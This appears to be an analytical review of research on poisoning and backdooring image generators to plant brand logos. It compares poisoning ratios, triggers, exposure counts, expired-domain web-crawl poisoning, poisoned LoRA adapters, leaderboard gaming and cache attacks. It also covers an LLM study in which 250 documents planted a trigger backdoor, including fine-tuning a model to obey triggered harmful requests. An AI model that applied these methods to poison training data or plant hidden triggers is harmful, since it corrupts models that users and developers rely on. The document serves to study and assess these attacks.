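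The closest evidence on trigger-free poisoning at ratios below 25% comes from the DIAGNOSIS experiments, where the planted warp had little or no effect at those ratios. Attacks with a trigger can succeed at far lower ratios. For example, *TooBad* (2026) reports a 68.4% success rate with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

### Other base models

Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is older than SDXL, and FLUX on fully poisoned sets:

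| Base model | LIR, Midjourney | LIR, tarot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.63% | 44.88% |
| SDXL | 45.00% | 39.68% |
| FLUX | 23.88% | 33.88% |

The attack therefore works on more than one model. But Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, and note in their supplement that the values change with the choice of logos. The order also changes with the training set. SDXL has the highest LIR on the Midjourney set, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the highest on the tarot set.

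Training settings, such as the size of each training step, affect how much a model learns in a fixed number of epochs, so FLUX's figures could be lower simply because it learned more slowly. SDXL may also have an advantage because the attacker's software uses SDXL to draw the logos into the training images.

Sun and colleagues seem to have run the only later test of the method, in 2026 on FLUX.1-dev. To compare the method with their own hidden-logo attack, they fine-tuned a separate model for each of six logos, using 1,000 generated images with plain backgrounds. Each logo's pixels differed from their surroundings by only 2 on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

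With the KAIST approach, the models rarely drew the logos. Only the Apple and McDonald's logos appeared, and they were always visible, although the aim was to hide them. Sun and colleagues suspect that FLUX sometimes draws these two common logos even without this training. If so, the training may have had no effect.

This task was much harder than the KAIST one, where the logo blends into the scene but people can still see it. Sun and colleagues explain that such a faint logo contributes very little to the training loss, so the model tends to ignore it. The failure suggests that many poisoned images aren't enough if the design is too faint in each one. Sun and colleagues got better results by giving the logo extra weight during training and then gradually fading it, but an attacker who only supplies the data can't do that.

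### Poison exposures before the first logo

The FAE figures also give a rough count of the poison exposures a model needed before it first drew the logo:

| Training set | Poisoning ratio | Calculation | Poison exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 25% | 750 × 28.00 | about 21,000 |
| Midjourney | 50% | 1,500 × 19.50 | about 29,000 |
| Midjourney | 100% | 3,000 × 10.38 | about 31,000 |
| Tarot | 25% | 19.5 × 82.25 | about 1,600 |
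| Tarot | 50% | 39 × 42.50 | about 1,700 |
| Tarot | 100% | 78 × 28.00 | about 2,200 |

These exposure counts are calculated from published averages; Jang and colleagues did not measure exposures themselves. Within each dataset, quadrupling the poisoning ratio from 25% to 100% raises the count by only 48% on Midjourney and 36% on tarot. At a ratio of 25%, the Midjourney model had also trained on about 63,000 clean images by the time the logo first appeared. These clean images increased the number of epochs before the logo appeared, but not the number of poisoned images needed.

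The number of exposures before a model starts to draw a logo differs between the datasets by a factor of 13 to 18, so there is no single threshold. The tarot cards share a style, and the test prompts specify that style, so a tarot model has a narrower range of pictures to learn. When every image was poisoned, the tarot model had also trained on each image more often before the logo first appeared, an average of 28 times compared with about 10 for the Midjourney model.

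The calculation assumes that edited images replaced their originals, keeping the training set the same size. If Jang and colleagues instead added edited copies to the originals at the lower ratios, a 25% share of the Midjourney set would mean 1,000 edited copies alongside 3,000 originals, and a 50% share would mean 3,000 copies. The counts would then be much less steady, at 28,000 for a 25% share, 58,500 for 50% and 31,000 for 100%.

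It also assumes that training uses each image once per epoch. Some training programs can repeat images within an epoch. If the tarot runs did this, the true tarot counts would be higher and the gap between the datasets smaller.

The rise in the count at higher ratios may partly come from how FAE is measured. Tests happen once per epoch, which on Midjourney is every 750 exposures at a ratio of 25% but every 3,000 at 100%. More frequent tests are more likely to catch an early logo. The 25% counts would also be too low if some logos never appeared and Jang and colleagues left them out of the average.

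### Does the share or the number matter?

If the attack depends on how many times the model sees poisoned images, clean images only slow it, and an attacker could make up for a low poisoning ratio with longer training or a larger dataset. If it depends on the share of images that are poisoned, clean images limit how often the logo appears, however long training lasts.

The steady exposure counts suggest that the number of poisoned images the model sees matters more than their share of the data, but chance could also produce this pattern. If a logo is a quarter as likely to appear, it takes about four times as long to turn up. So even if only the share mattered, a lower ratio would tend to mean a later first logo and a similar exposure count. But this can't explain most of the delay. At an LIR of 10.5%, generating four pictures per epoch should produce a logo within about three epochs on average,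 whereas the average FAE was 28. The model must have spent most of that time learning to draw the logo.

Within either dataset, LIR doesn't separate the effect of the share of poisoned images from the effect of the number seen in training, because Jang and colleagues measured it after the same number of epochs at every ratio. By epoch 20, the Midjourney models had seen 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 poisoned images, in exact proportion to their share of the dataset.

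Comparing the two datasets gives some evidence that the share of poisoned images matters more than the number. The fully poisoned tarot model had processed only 3,900 poisoned images when 39.68% of its pictures contained the logo. The Midjourney model with a quarter of its images poisoned had processed 15,000, nearly four times as many, but only 10.5% of its pictures contained the logo. This evidence is weak because some of the difference could come from the datasets themselves.

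The number of exposures may largely determine how soon the model learns to draw the logo, which FAE measures. The share of poisoned images may then determine how often the model draws it, because clean images keep teaching the model to leave the logo out.

The distinction matters at ratios below those Jang and colleagues tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the first logo always appears after 21,000 exposures, although the tarot results show that this figure doesn't hold for every dataset. In a set of 3,000 images with 5% poisoned, the logo would take 140 epochs to appear, seven times as long as the training used to measure LIR. In a set of 300,000 images with the same ratio, it would appear during the second epoch. But if LIR stays at about half the ratio, only 2% or 3% of the pictures from either model would contain the logo.

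Jang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep the same 750 poisoned images, vary the number of clean ones, and compare models after each had trained on the poisoned images the same number of times.

### Evidence from language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained most of the larger models on more text, as is normal practice.

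Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

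The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They trained on each sample only once, so the number of poisoned samples here equals the number of exposures.

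This is strong evidence that, when there is a trigger, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to stop writing gibberish after it. But the evidence doesn't show whether the same holds without a trigger, where training on clean images directly counteracts the attack.

The fine-tuning experiment shows the difference. Some of its clean samples taught the opposite behaviour by pairing a harmful request that had no trigger with a refusal. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of these and poisoned samples. The clean data they increased a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which have little to do with whether the model should obey a harmful request. To imitate the trigger-free case, they would have had to increase the number of refusals and remove the trigger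 that distinguished the two kinds of request.

The poisoned models still wrote coherent text on prompts without the trigger. That would be a failure for someone who wants a logo to appear on ordinary prompts.

One of their smaller experiments may help explain why the Midjourney exposure count rises with the ratio. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. Working with Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in certain batches. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned samples into one batch wastes some of them. A higher poisoning ratio also puts more logos into each batch, which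 may waste exposures in image generators in the same way.

### How many images a model needs to imitate a person or style

Research on image generators also suggests that a small number of images can be enough if the prompt names what the model should draw. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma et al., 2025) estimates that a model needs 200 to 700 training images of a person or art style before it can imitate them. This "imitation threshold" depends on the model and on whether it is imitating a face or a style.

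Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they used existing models whose training data is public. For many celebrities, politicians and artists, they counted the relevant training images for each name, asked the model for new pictures, and measured how closely these resembled the originals. They then sorted the names by number of images and used a statistical method to find where the resemblance first jumped. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the jump came at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. Some estimates for art styles fell below the overall range, including 112 for classical artists.

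These are tiny shares of datasets that contain billions of images. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which trained on a larger dataset, had higher thresholds for faces, at 527 images for celebrities and 369 for politicians. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's different text encoder, the part that processes the prompt, rather than to the amount of clean data. They found almost the same threshold for politicians in all five models of the first Stable Diffusion series.

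But every prompt in this study contained the name of the person or artist, and the researchers counted images whose captions contained that name. The name therefore works much like a trigger, because it links the prompt to the relevant training images, and pictures of other people don't teach the model that this person looks different. A logo that no caption mentions has no such word. The results also don't show how often the person would appear in a picture when nobody asked for them.

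The method has other limits as a guide to branding attacks. Verma and colleagues compared different people in the same model instead of varying the number of images of one person, so differences between people could affect the estimates. They also studied the original training of large models and left fine-tuning to future research. The threshold for fine-tuning could be much lower, because methods such as DreamBooth can teach a model a new subject from a handful of pictures.

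Their exceptions suggest that the kind of image matters as well as the number. The training data contained 706 images of the American television personality Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold for celebrities, but the model imitated her poorly. She was alone in only six of those images. Verma and colleagues suggest that connecting a name to a face is harder for a model when other people are in the picture. A branding attack doesn't need to connect a name to a face, but its logo is usually a small part of a busy scene, so 700 such images may teach a model less about the logo than 700 close-ups would about a face.

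## Why does tying the logo to a word or subject need far less data?

Jang and colleagues also ran their attack with triggers. Poisoning 5% of the training images put the logo in over 45% of the test pictures, slightly more than poisoning the whole set did without a trigger.

They tried two kinds of trigger on the Midjourney set. In the phrase version, they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images and to no others. In the subject version, they left the captions alone and put the logo only into images whose captions mentioned a particular subject, such as a backpack. The image counts in this table assume a training set of 3,000:

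| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | LIR, phrase | FAE, phrase | LIR, backpack | FAE, backpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 6.5% | 14.5 | 8.5% | 12.0 |
| 5% | 150 | 45.5% | 9.5 | 48.5% | 6.0 |
| 10% | 300 | 51.5% | 7.5 | 61.0% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 750 | 65.0% | 5.0 | 78.5% | 3.5 |

The comparison with the trigger-free results is rougher than it looks. Jang and colleagues don't say how many logos they averaged over here or which prompts they used to measure LIR, though these presumably contained the trigger. All sixteen results are multiples of one half, which suggests they used two logos, compared with eight in the trigger-free experiments. At a 1% ratio, the rates are low enough that the detector's false alarms could account for a good part of them.

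The comparison is fairer on FAE, because the backpack prompt used to measure it also ends with "4K, high quality" and so contains both triggers. With 25% of the images poisoned, the logo first appeared after an average of 28 epochs without a trigger, 5 with the phrase as the trigger and 3.5 with the backpack as the trigger. These averages correspond to about 21,000, 3,750 and 2,600 poison exposures.

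### A small share of the set, a large share of the subject

The poisoning ratio is a share of the whole training set, but a model learns what a backpack looks like mainly from pictures of backpacks. Suppose 40 of 3,000 training images show a backpack and an attacker puts a logo on 30 of them. The poisoning ratio is 1%, but 75% of the backpacks have the logo. If the attacker had scattered the same 30 logos over the whole set, only about 1% of the backpacks would have one.

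Write $r$ for the poisoning ratio and $q$ for the share of training captions that contain the trigger. If the attacker poisons only images with those captions, a model that matched its training data perfectly would follow

$$P(\text{logo} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{r}{q}$$

and would never draw the logo on other prompts. For the 40 backpacks, $q$ is 1.33%, which gives 75%. A common subject offers much less of an advantage. If 1,200 of the images showed a woman and the attacker put the 30 logos on those, the result would be 2.5%.

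Only the clean images that share the trigger train the model to leave the logo out when that trigger appears. In the example, ten clean images of backpacks do this, compared with 2,970 clean images in a trigger-free attack with the same ratio.

In the phrase version, only poisoned images have the phrase in their captions, so $r = q$ and the formula predicts the logo in every picture, even at a ratio of 1%, but the measured rate was 6.5%. If LIR was again measured after 20 epochs, the model had trained on pictures with the logo only 600 times in total, which was probably too few to learn the design well. So a trigger removes most of the dilution, but the model still needs enough examples of the logo.

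The backpack results are harder to compare with the formula because Jang and colleagues don't report how many clean backpack images stayed in the set. Still, the logo appeared more often with the backpack than with the phrase at every ratio. A backpack has an obvious place for a logo, so the model only has to learn to draw it there, whereas the phrase can come with any scene.

### Nightshade and concept sparsity

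Jang and colleagues took this argument from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attack that makes a model draw, say, a cat when the user asks for a dog. An attacker who wants to change only the pictures of dogs has to compete only with the clean pictures of dogs, which are far fewer than the images in the whole training set. *Nightshade* contrasts this with the common view that poisoning a model takes poisoned samples amounting to nearly 20% of its training set, which seemed to rule out attacks on models trained on billions of images.

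They called this "concept sparsity" and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the concepts they checked each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of captions. Words people often use in image prompts were also rare. "Night" appeared in 0.22% of captions and "alien" in 0.0087%. Captions can refer to a concept without naming it, so they also counted captions with a related meaning. By that measure, more than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of images.

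Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats, which took 500 to 1,000 poisoned samples. These pairs are easy to catch because the picture doesn't match its caption. They are also inefficient because different cat pictures pull the model in slightly different directions. With Nightshade's computed noise, each picture still appears to match its caption, and all the samples push the model the same way. Fewer than 100 of these optimized samples were enough to take control of one prompt in SDXL.

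They also found that the number of poisoned samples an attack needed depended on how much clean data the concept had. On average, the attack succeeded once the poisoned samples equalled about 2% of the concept's clean samples. If the same proportion held in LAION-Aesthetic, a concept with 240,000 clean images would need 4,800 poisoned ones, which is 0.0008% of the collection.

This supports the sparsity argument, but the sample counts don't apply to logos. With 2% of a concept's images poisoned, the formula above predicts a wrong picture about 2% of the time. Nightshade does much better because the noise gives each image an unusually strong influence on the model. A logo blended into a picture doesn't add that influence, and 30 poisoned backpack pictures gave an LIR of only 8.5%.

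The Nightshade results date from 2023, and researchers have since found ways to remove the noise. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, describe a system that correctly flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Because Nightshade is publicly available, they could make as many poisoned examples as they needed and train a model to recognise the noise. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, LightShed suppresses the content of the picture, estimates the added noise $\hat\delta$ and subtracts it:

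$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models now threaten protective noise in general. These countermeasures weaken Nightshade, but concept sparsity doesn't depend on the noise. The countermeasures may also do little against a visible logo, because it is part of the picture's content.

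### Triggers made of two words

A pair of words is much rarer than either word alone. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) used pairs such as "doctor" and "reading" as triggers, so that a prompt with both words produced a feature the user hadn't asked for. They chose everyday words so that users would be likely to type them together.

Naseh and colleagues counted how many captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images, contained each pair of words. "President" and "writing" occurred together in 1,005 captions, "doctor" and "reading" in 791, "Einstein" and "writing" in 88, and "professor" and "cinematic" in only 7. The attack used 400 poisoned images per pair. If those 400 were added to LAION-400M, they would make up about 0.0001% of the collection, but 34% of the images captioned with "doctor" and "reading" and 98% of those with "professor"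 and "cinematic". The researchers didn't train on that collection, so these shares only illustrate how rare a pair can be.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL on the 400 poisoned images and on clean images whose captions contained just one of the two words. The captions of the poisoned images left out the planted feature, as in the KAIST attack. They then generated 6,000 pictures per case from 300 varied prompts, and a vision-language model checked each picture for the feature:

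| Trigger words | Planted feature | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| professor, cinematic | woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| doctor, reading | dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

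The poisoned model drew old people 68.8% of the time, but the clean model already drew them 43.9% of the time, so poisoning raised the rate by only 24.9 percentage points.

The measured rate also depends on the test prompts. On a single fixed prompt, the doctor feature appeared in all 1,000 pictures and Einstein's top hat in 74.3%, well above the rates for varied prompts. If Jang and colleagues measured their triggered LIR on a narrow set of prompts, it could be too high for the same reason.

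Naseh and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by varying the number of clean images that shared one of the trigger words. The more of these images they included, the less often the planted feature appeared on prompts with only that word, but they didn't eliminate this leakage. After the attack on "professor" and "cinematic", the share of women in pictures prompted with "professor" alone rose from 14.7% to 59.7%.

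Unrelated clean images did less to stop the attack. Naseh and colleagues mixed the 400 poisoned images into sets of up to 200,000 (0.2% of the largest set) and report that the planted features still appeared well above the clean model's rate. These were mostly broad features that the base model could already draw, such as a top hat or an older face. Their illustrations include a boy in a Nike T-shirt, but none of the six cases they measured was a logo. A model needs more examples to learn a new logo than to add a familiar object, such as a hat, to pictures of Einstein.

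### How much dilution a trigger can stand

SilentBadDiffusion gives a less favourable result for the attacker. Its trigger is a prompt that lists the elements of a copyrighted picture. In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker owns the copyright and wants to sue the company that trained the model. An AI model picks out the picture's main elements, about five on average, and an image generator draws a new scene around each one. A similarity check rejects any scene that looks too much like the original.

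With 5%, 10% and 15% of the data poisoned, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced Pokémon targets in 9%, 33% and 37% of pictures, and Midjourney targets in 17%, 48% and 55%. Wang and colleagues then tested much lower ratios in two ways, by adding clean images and by removing poisoned ones. Put together, their results separate the number of poisoned images from their share:

| Poisoned images (average) | Clean images | Poisoning ratio | Pictures that copied the target |
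|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The success rate rises and falls with the share of training images that are poisoned. With 118 poisoned images, it fell from 25% to 1% as the clean set grew. When the share was nearly the same, 118 poisoned images among 30,000 clean ones did only slightly better than 36 among 10,000.

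A trigger therefore doesn't make an attack immune to dilution by clean data. This result is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found in language models, where a hundred times more clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned samples an attack needed. One possible reason is that SilentBadDiffusion's trigger consists of ordinary descriptions, so many clean captions share some of its words and weaken it. Training length could also explain the difference, because if the models trained for a fixed number of steps, those with more clean images trained on each poisoned image fewer times.

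Whether 1.13% counts as success depends on what the attacker wants. Someone planning a lawsuit can generate a few hundred pictures and keep the ones that copy the original. But an advertiser would gain little from a logo that appears in about one picture in 90, and only when someone types a particular prompt.

Wang and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on more capable models. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the success rate on Pokémon rose from 9% with Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 33% with version 1.4, which had trained for longer. They think this is because the later versions are better at combining several elements in one picture. The models are old and closely related, so the trend may not extend to others.

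### When everyone types the trigger

Researchers disagree about whether some of these attacks have a trigger. Jang and colleagues class Nightshade as trigger-based because it affects only prompts about a chosen subject. Shan and colleagues say it needs no trigger, because the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) instead classifies attacks by whether the image still matches its caption, and groups Nightshade with SilentBadDiffusion and the attack by Naseh and colleagues.

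If any word or subject that switches the effect on counts as a trigger, then "dog" and "4K, high quality" are both triggers. But someone who ends every prompt with "4K, high quality" would see the logo just as they would in a trigger-free attack, and would have no reason to suspect the phrase.

What matters to such a user is how often the trigger turns up in their own prompts. If that share is $u$, the perfect model from earlier would draw the logo in this share of all their pictures:

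$$u \cdot \frac{r}{q}$$

When the trigger is as common in users' prompts as in the training captions, $u$ equals $q$ and the result is $r$, the same as without a trigger. A trigger therefore concentrates the logo in certain pictures, and increases the total only if users type it more often than it appears in the training captions. Jang and colleagues similarly say that the attack is most efficient when the trigger is rare in training but common in use.

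At the measured rates, if half of a user's prompts contain "4K, high quality", poisoning 5% of the data would put the logo in about 23% of all their pictures. Trigger-free poisoning needed a 50% ratio to reach a similar rate, 25.63%. If one prompt in 200 asks for a backpack, the subject version would put the logo in nearly half of the backpack pictures but only about one in 400 pictures overall, far less than the 10.5% from trigger-free poisoning at a 25% ratio.

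The Midjourney captions are prompts that people wrote. If "4K, high quality" is as common in prompts as Jang and colleagues suggest, some clean captions probably contain it or something similar, and those images would weaken the link between the phrase and the logo. They don't report how often the phrase appears in the captions. A popular phrase also makes the attack easier to notice, because whoever tests the model is likely to type it too.

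The phrase version also depends on the user keeping the captions that came with the data. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of current image generators use vision-language models to write detailed captions for their training images. New captions would probably drop "4K, high quality" but keep the word "backpack", so the subject version could still work. The new captions might also mention the logo, which would make it less likely to appear when a prompt doesn't ask for it.

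Attackers can also exploit automatic captions by altering an image so that the captioning model describes it wrongly. Wu and colleagues did this to commercial captioning systems from Google and Microsoft with a success rate of over 73%.

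## Could an attacker supply that much, and does the effect spread?

Whether an attacker can poison a quarter of a training set depends mostly on who assembles it. An attacker who uploads a fine-tuning dataset chooses every image in it and can poison any share of them. One who wants to get a logo into a web crawl of several hundred million images can change only the few they can gain control of.

### Uploading a fine-tuning dataset

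Poisoning 25% of the images takes about 20 edited cards in the tarot set and 750 edited images in the Midjourney set. Jang and colleagues automated the editing, so neither is much work. They used only 3,000 images from the full Midjourney collection because they had limited computing power. Poisoning a quarter of the full collection would be harder, because it has 1.2 million images and an attacker would have to edit 300,000 of them.

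An uploader also decides which images to leave out. The editing works badly on smooth images such as snowfields, where the logo either fails to appear or stands out too much. Jang and colleagues dropped images where the editing kept failing and prioritized complex ones, where a logo is easier to hide. An attacker can do the same with a new collection, but if the upload is presented as a copy of a known dataset, anyone who compares it with the original will find images missing.

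An attacker can't control what users do with a poisoned dataset after they download it. If a user mixes 3,000 poisoned images with 9,000 clean ones, the poisoning ratio falls to 25%. With 27,000 clean images it falls to 10%, which is lower than any trigger-free ratio in the KAIST study. The attacker also needs people to download the dataset. Jang and colleagues trained on their own poisoned sets, so their experiments don't show how many people would download one.

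### Buying into a web crawl

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could change well-known web datasets. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user of such a list has to download the images themselves. If a listed site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address.

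The captions stay in the list, where the attacker can't change them. That is no obstacle to trigger-free branding, which leaves the captions alone anyway. The obstacle is the number of images. These are the figures for LAION-400M, which lists 408 million:

| | Share of the dataset | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Domains costing $60 a year | 0.01% | about 41,000 |
| Domains costing $1,000 | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
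| All expired domains | 0.71% | about 2.9 million |
| Lowest trigger-free ratio in the KAIST study | 25% | 102 million |

Even an attacker who bought every expired domain would fall short of 25% by a factor of 35. Carlini and colleagues counted the expired domains in 2022. The share has probably grown since, because older datasets in their comparison had higher shares, but the highest they found in any dataset was 6.48%, in PubFig, a 2010 collection of about 60,000 photographs of well-known people.

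A model might well learn what a logo looks like from 41,000 images. But if the formula for an ideal model gives the upper limit, an attacker who spent $60 could make the logo appear in at most one in 10,000 generated images.

Aiming at a single subject helps less here than it does in fine-tuning, because the buyer can only replace images on expired sites. If those sites are typical of the whole list, the buyer could replace about 0.71% of its pictures of backpacks, or of any other subject. That is less than the roughly 2% Nightshade needed on average, even with its specially computed noise. The exception would be a subject whose pictures came largely from a few defunct websites, such as the products of a closed shop.

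Carlini and colleagues showed that a very small number of images can do another kind of damage. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) hosted on domains that cost $1,000 in total. They then trained a CLIP model on the altered data. CLIP models match images with text and don't generate pictures. In one test, they tried to make the model mistake a particular image for a chosen kind of object, and succeeded 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a particular image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

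The CLIP attack doesn't show that branding works at 0.00025%, because it only has to make the model wrong about one image that the attacker picked in advance. That image acts as a trigger, and the model learns little about it from the other 400 million images. Without a trigger, the formula predicts a logo in one picture in 400,000 at this ratio.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to poison a much larger share of Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker can predict when the snapshot program will copy each article and edit it just beforehand. The researchers estimate that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable. But these are edits to text, and the researchers expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below that figure.

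### Training on a poisoned model's pictures

A logo could also reach new training sets without further work by the attacker, because people share the pictures they generate and others train models on them. Jang and colleagues tested this secondary poisoning by fine-tuning a second model on pictures from a poisoned one, without filtering the pictures for logos. The second model also drew the logo.

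The first three columns below come from their four trials. The last is a prediction of the second model's LIR based on the Midjourney results at 25%, 50% and 100%, assuming that the poisoning ratio of its training set equals the first model's LIR.

| Trial | LIR, first model | LIR, second model | Predicted LIR, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% | 26% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% | 24% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% | 21% |
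| 4 | 18% | 7% | about 8% |

In three of the four trials, the second model kept between 81% and 85% of the first model's LIR, which is more than predicted. The predicted effect roughly halves with each new model, because a fully poisoned training set gives an LIR of 45% and a training set with a 45% poisoning ratio gives about 23%. Only the weakest trial matched its prediction, which extends the trend below the lowest ratio that Jang and colleagues tested.

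They attribute the difference from their earlier results to the use of different logos, which is plausible, since some logos must be easier to learn than others. A logo may also become easier to learn once a model has redrawn it, because the first model has simplified it and put it where such models tend to put things. Or the first model's pictures may contain distorted logos that the detector missed, in which case the second model trained on more logos than the LIR indicates.

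The trials are too small to settle this. If each rate comes from 100 pictures, as elsewhere in the study, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a fall of eight points in one trial could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all four falls together.

Nobody in the study trained a third model, so the effect on later models is guesswork. If each model kept 84% of the previous one's rate, an LIR of 51% would fall to 43%, 36% and then 30%. On the halving estimate, 45% would fall to 23%, about 10% and then 4%. The weakest trial suggests that the decline speeds up once the rate is low, so the first set of figures may be too high.

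Both chains assume that every training picture comes from the previous model, and this assumption matters more than the rate of decline. If a tenth of a training set comes from a poisoned model with an LIR of 45% and the rest is clean, the poisoning ratio is 4.5%. In the DIAGNOSIS experiments, a trigger-free mark on 5% of the training images had no detectable effect. A logo could therefore pass quite easily from one model to another trained only on its output, but it would probably fade quickly in a collection drawn from many sources.

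The chains also assume that people share pictures regardless of whether they contain the logo. If a share $p$ of the pictures has the logo and people are $k$ times as likely to share those, the logo's share of the published pictures is

$$\frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

With $p$ at 45%, doubling the chance that a picture with the logo is shared raises the proportion of shared pictures with the logo to 62%, and halving that chance lowers it to 29%. On the halving estimate, the LIR would stay at 45% only if people shared only pictures with the logo. Users who notice an unwanted logo are more likely to delete the picture, so selective sharing probably works against the attacker unless the logo goes unnoticed.

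### Other ways to plant a logo

An attacker who wants a brand in other people's pictures can publish a poisoned model instead of tampering with their training data, and push it up a leaderboard, where models compete on test scores or users' votes. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, researchers fine-tuned SDXL on 300 pictures with a Nike logo and 200 clean ones. With the trigger word "boy" in the prompt, the share of pictures with the logo rose from 0.9% to 96.9%.

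On the researchers' own leaderboard, the poisoned model rose from sixth place to fourth for how well its pictures matched the prompts, although it fell on image quality. Where rankings depend on anonymous votes, an attacker could also use the logo to tell which picture to vote for, for example by asking for a boy and looking for a Nike logo. The researchers only simulated this and submitted nothing to a real leaderboard. A shared model could also carry the near-invisible logos that Sun and colleagues designed to appear when an image is edited.

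A shared LoRA adapter can also carry a hidden behaviour. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made adapters that work normally until the prompt contains a phrase such as "cool car", then produce something else, such as a cat. This worked up to 99.8% of the time. They suggest advertising as one use, although replacing a car with a cat is a different task from adding a logo.

Their control experiment tested data poisoning alone. They trained an ordinary adapter on the same data, 30% of which was poisoned, and the attack worked only about 5% of the time. They attribute this to "car" and "cool car" being so close in meaning that the clean and poisoned examples pull a small adapter in opposite directions. They solved the problem by changing the training loss so that the model treats the trigger phrase as another name for the cat, but only the person running the training can make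 that change. The problem is probably smaller for branding, because drawing a logo on a backpack doesn't conflict with drawing the backpack, and the KAIST triggers worked far more often at a similar poisoning ratio.

Chen and colleagues focused on how an adapter spreads. Their attacker picks a popular paid adapter and releases a poisoned free version that looks just as good. They report success rates of about 100% on the sharing sites Civitai and Liblib, which failed to detect the adapters, and they have told the affected sites. The hidden behaviour also survived more than five merges with other models. Merging passes on the altered weights, whereas in secondary poisoning each new model has to learn the logo again from pictures.

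An attacker can also change what users get without altering the training data or the model. Some image services save computing time by storing half-finished pictures and reusing them when another user sends a similar prompt. Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, exploited this by sending the service prompts that mention a logo but otherwise resemble other users' prompts. A user whose prompt is close enough gets a picture that started from the attacker's half-finished one, sometimes with the logo still in it.

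The researchers tested this on their own copy of a caching system that Adobe had described, using a million real prompts and 300 poisoned ones. With FLUX as the image generator, the system used a poisoned entry for 3,646 prompts, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed a logo. That is about one in 475 of all the pictures, far below the rates from poisoned fine-tuning data, but the attack affects customers of a service who have never downloaded anything. The attacker first has to work out which prompts are in the cache, and recovering one typically took thousands of test prompts. The effect ends when the service clears the poisoned entries.

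### When would an attacker choose data?

An attacker who can persuade people to run a poisoned model has little reason to release a poisoned dataset instead. They can put the logo in as many training images as they like, change the training itself, and keep the images private. According to Chen and colleagues, model-sharing sites check preview images and text but have no tools to detect malicious behaviour in the weights. By contrast, anyone who downloads a dataset can inspect it, and in a trigger-free attack at least a quarter of the images may carry the logo.

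Models also have a large audience. *Exploiting Leaderboards* counted about 27.5 million downloads of text-to-image models from Hugging Face in a single month in 2025, including 3.7 million downloads of models adapted from other models. But there were about 47,000 adapted models, which averaged only 79 downloads each, so an attacker would still need to produce a popular one to reach many people.

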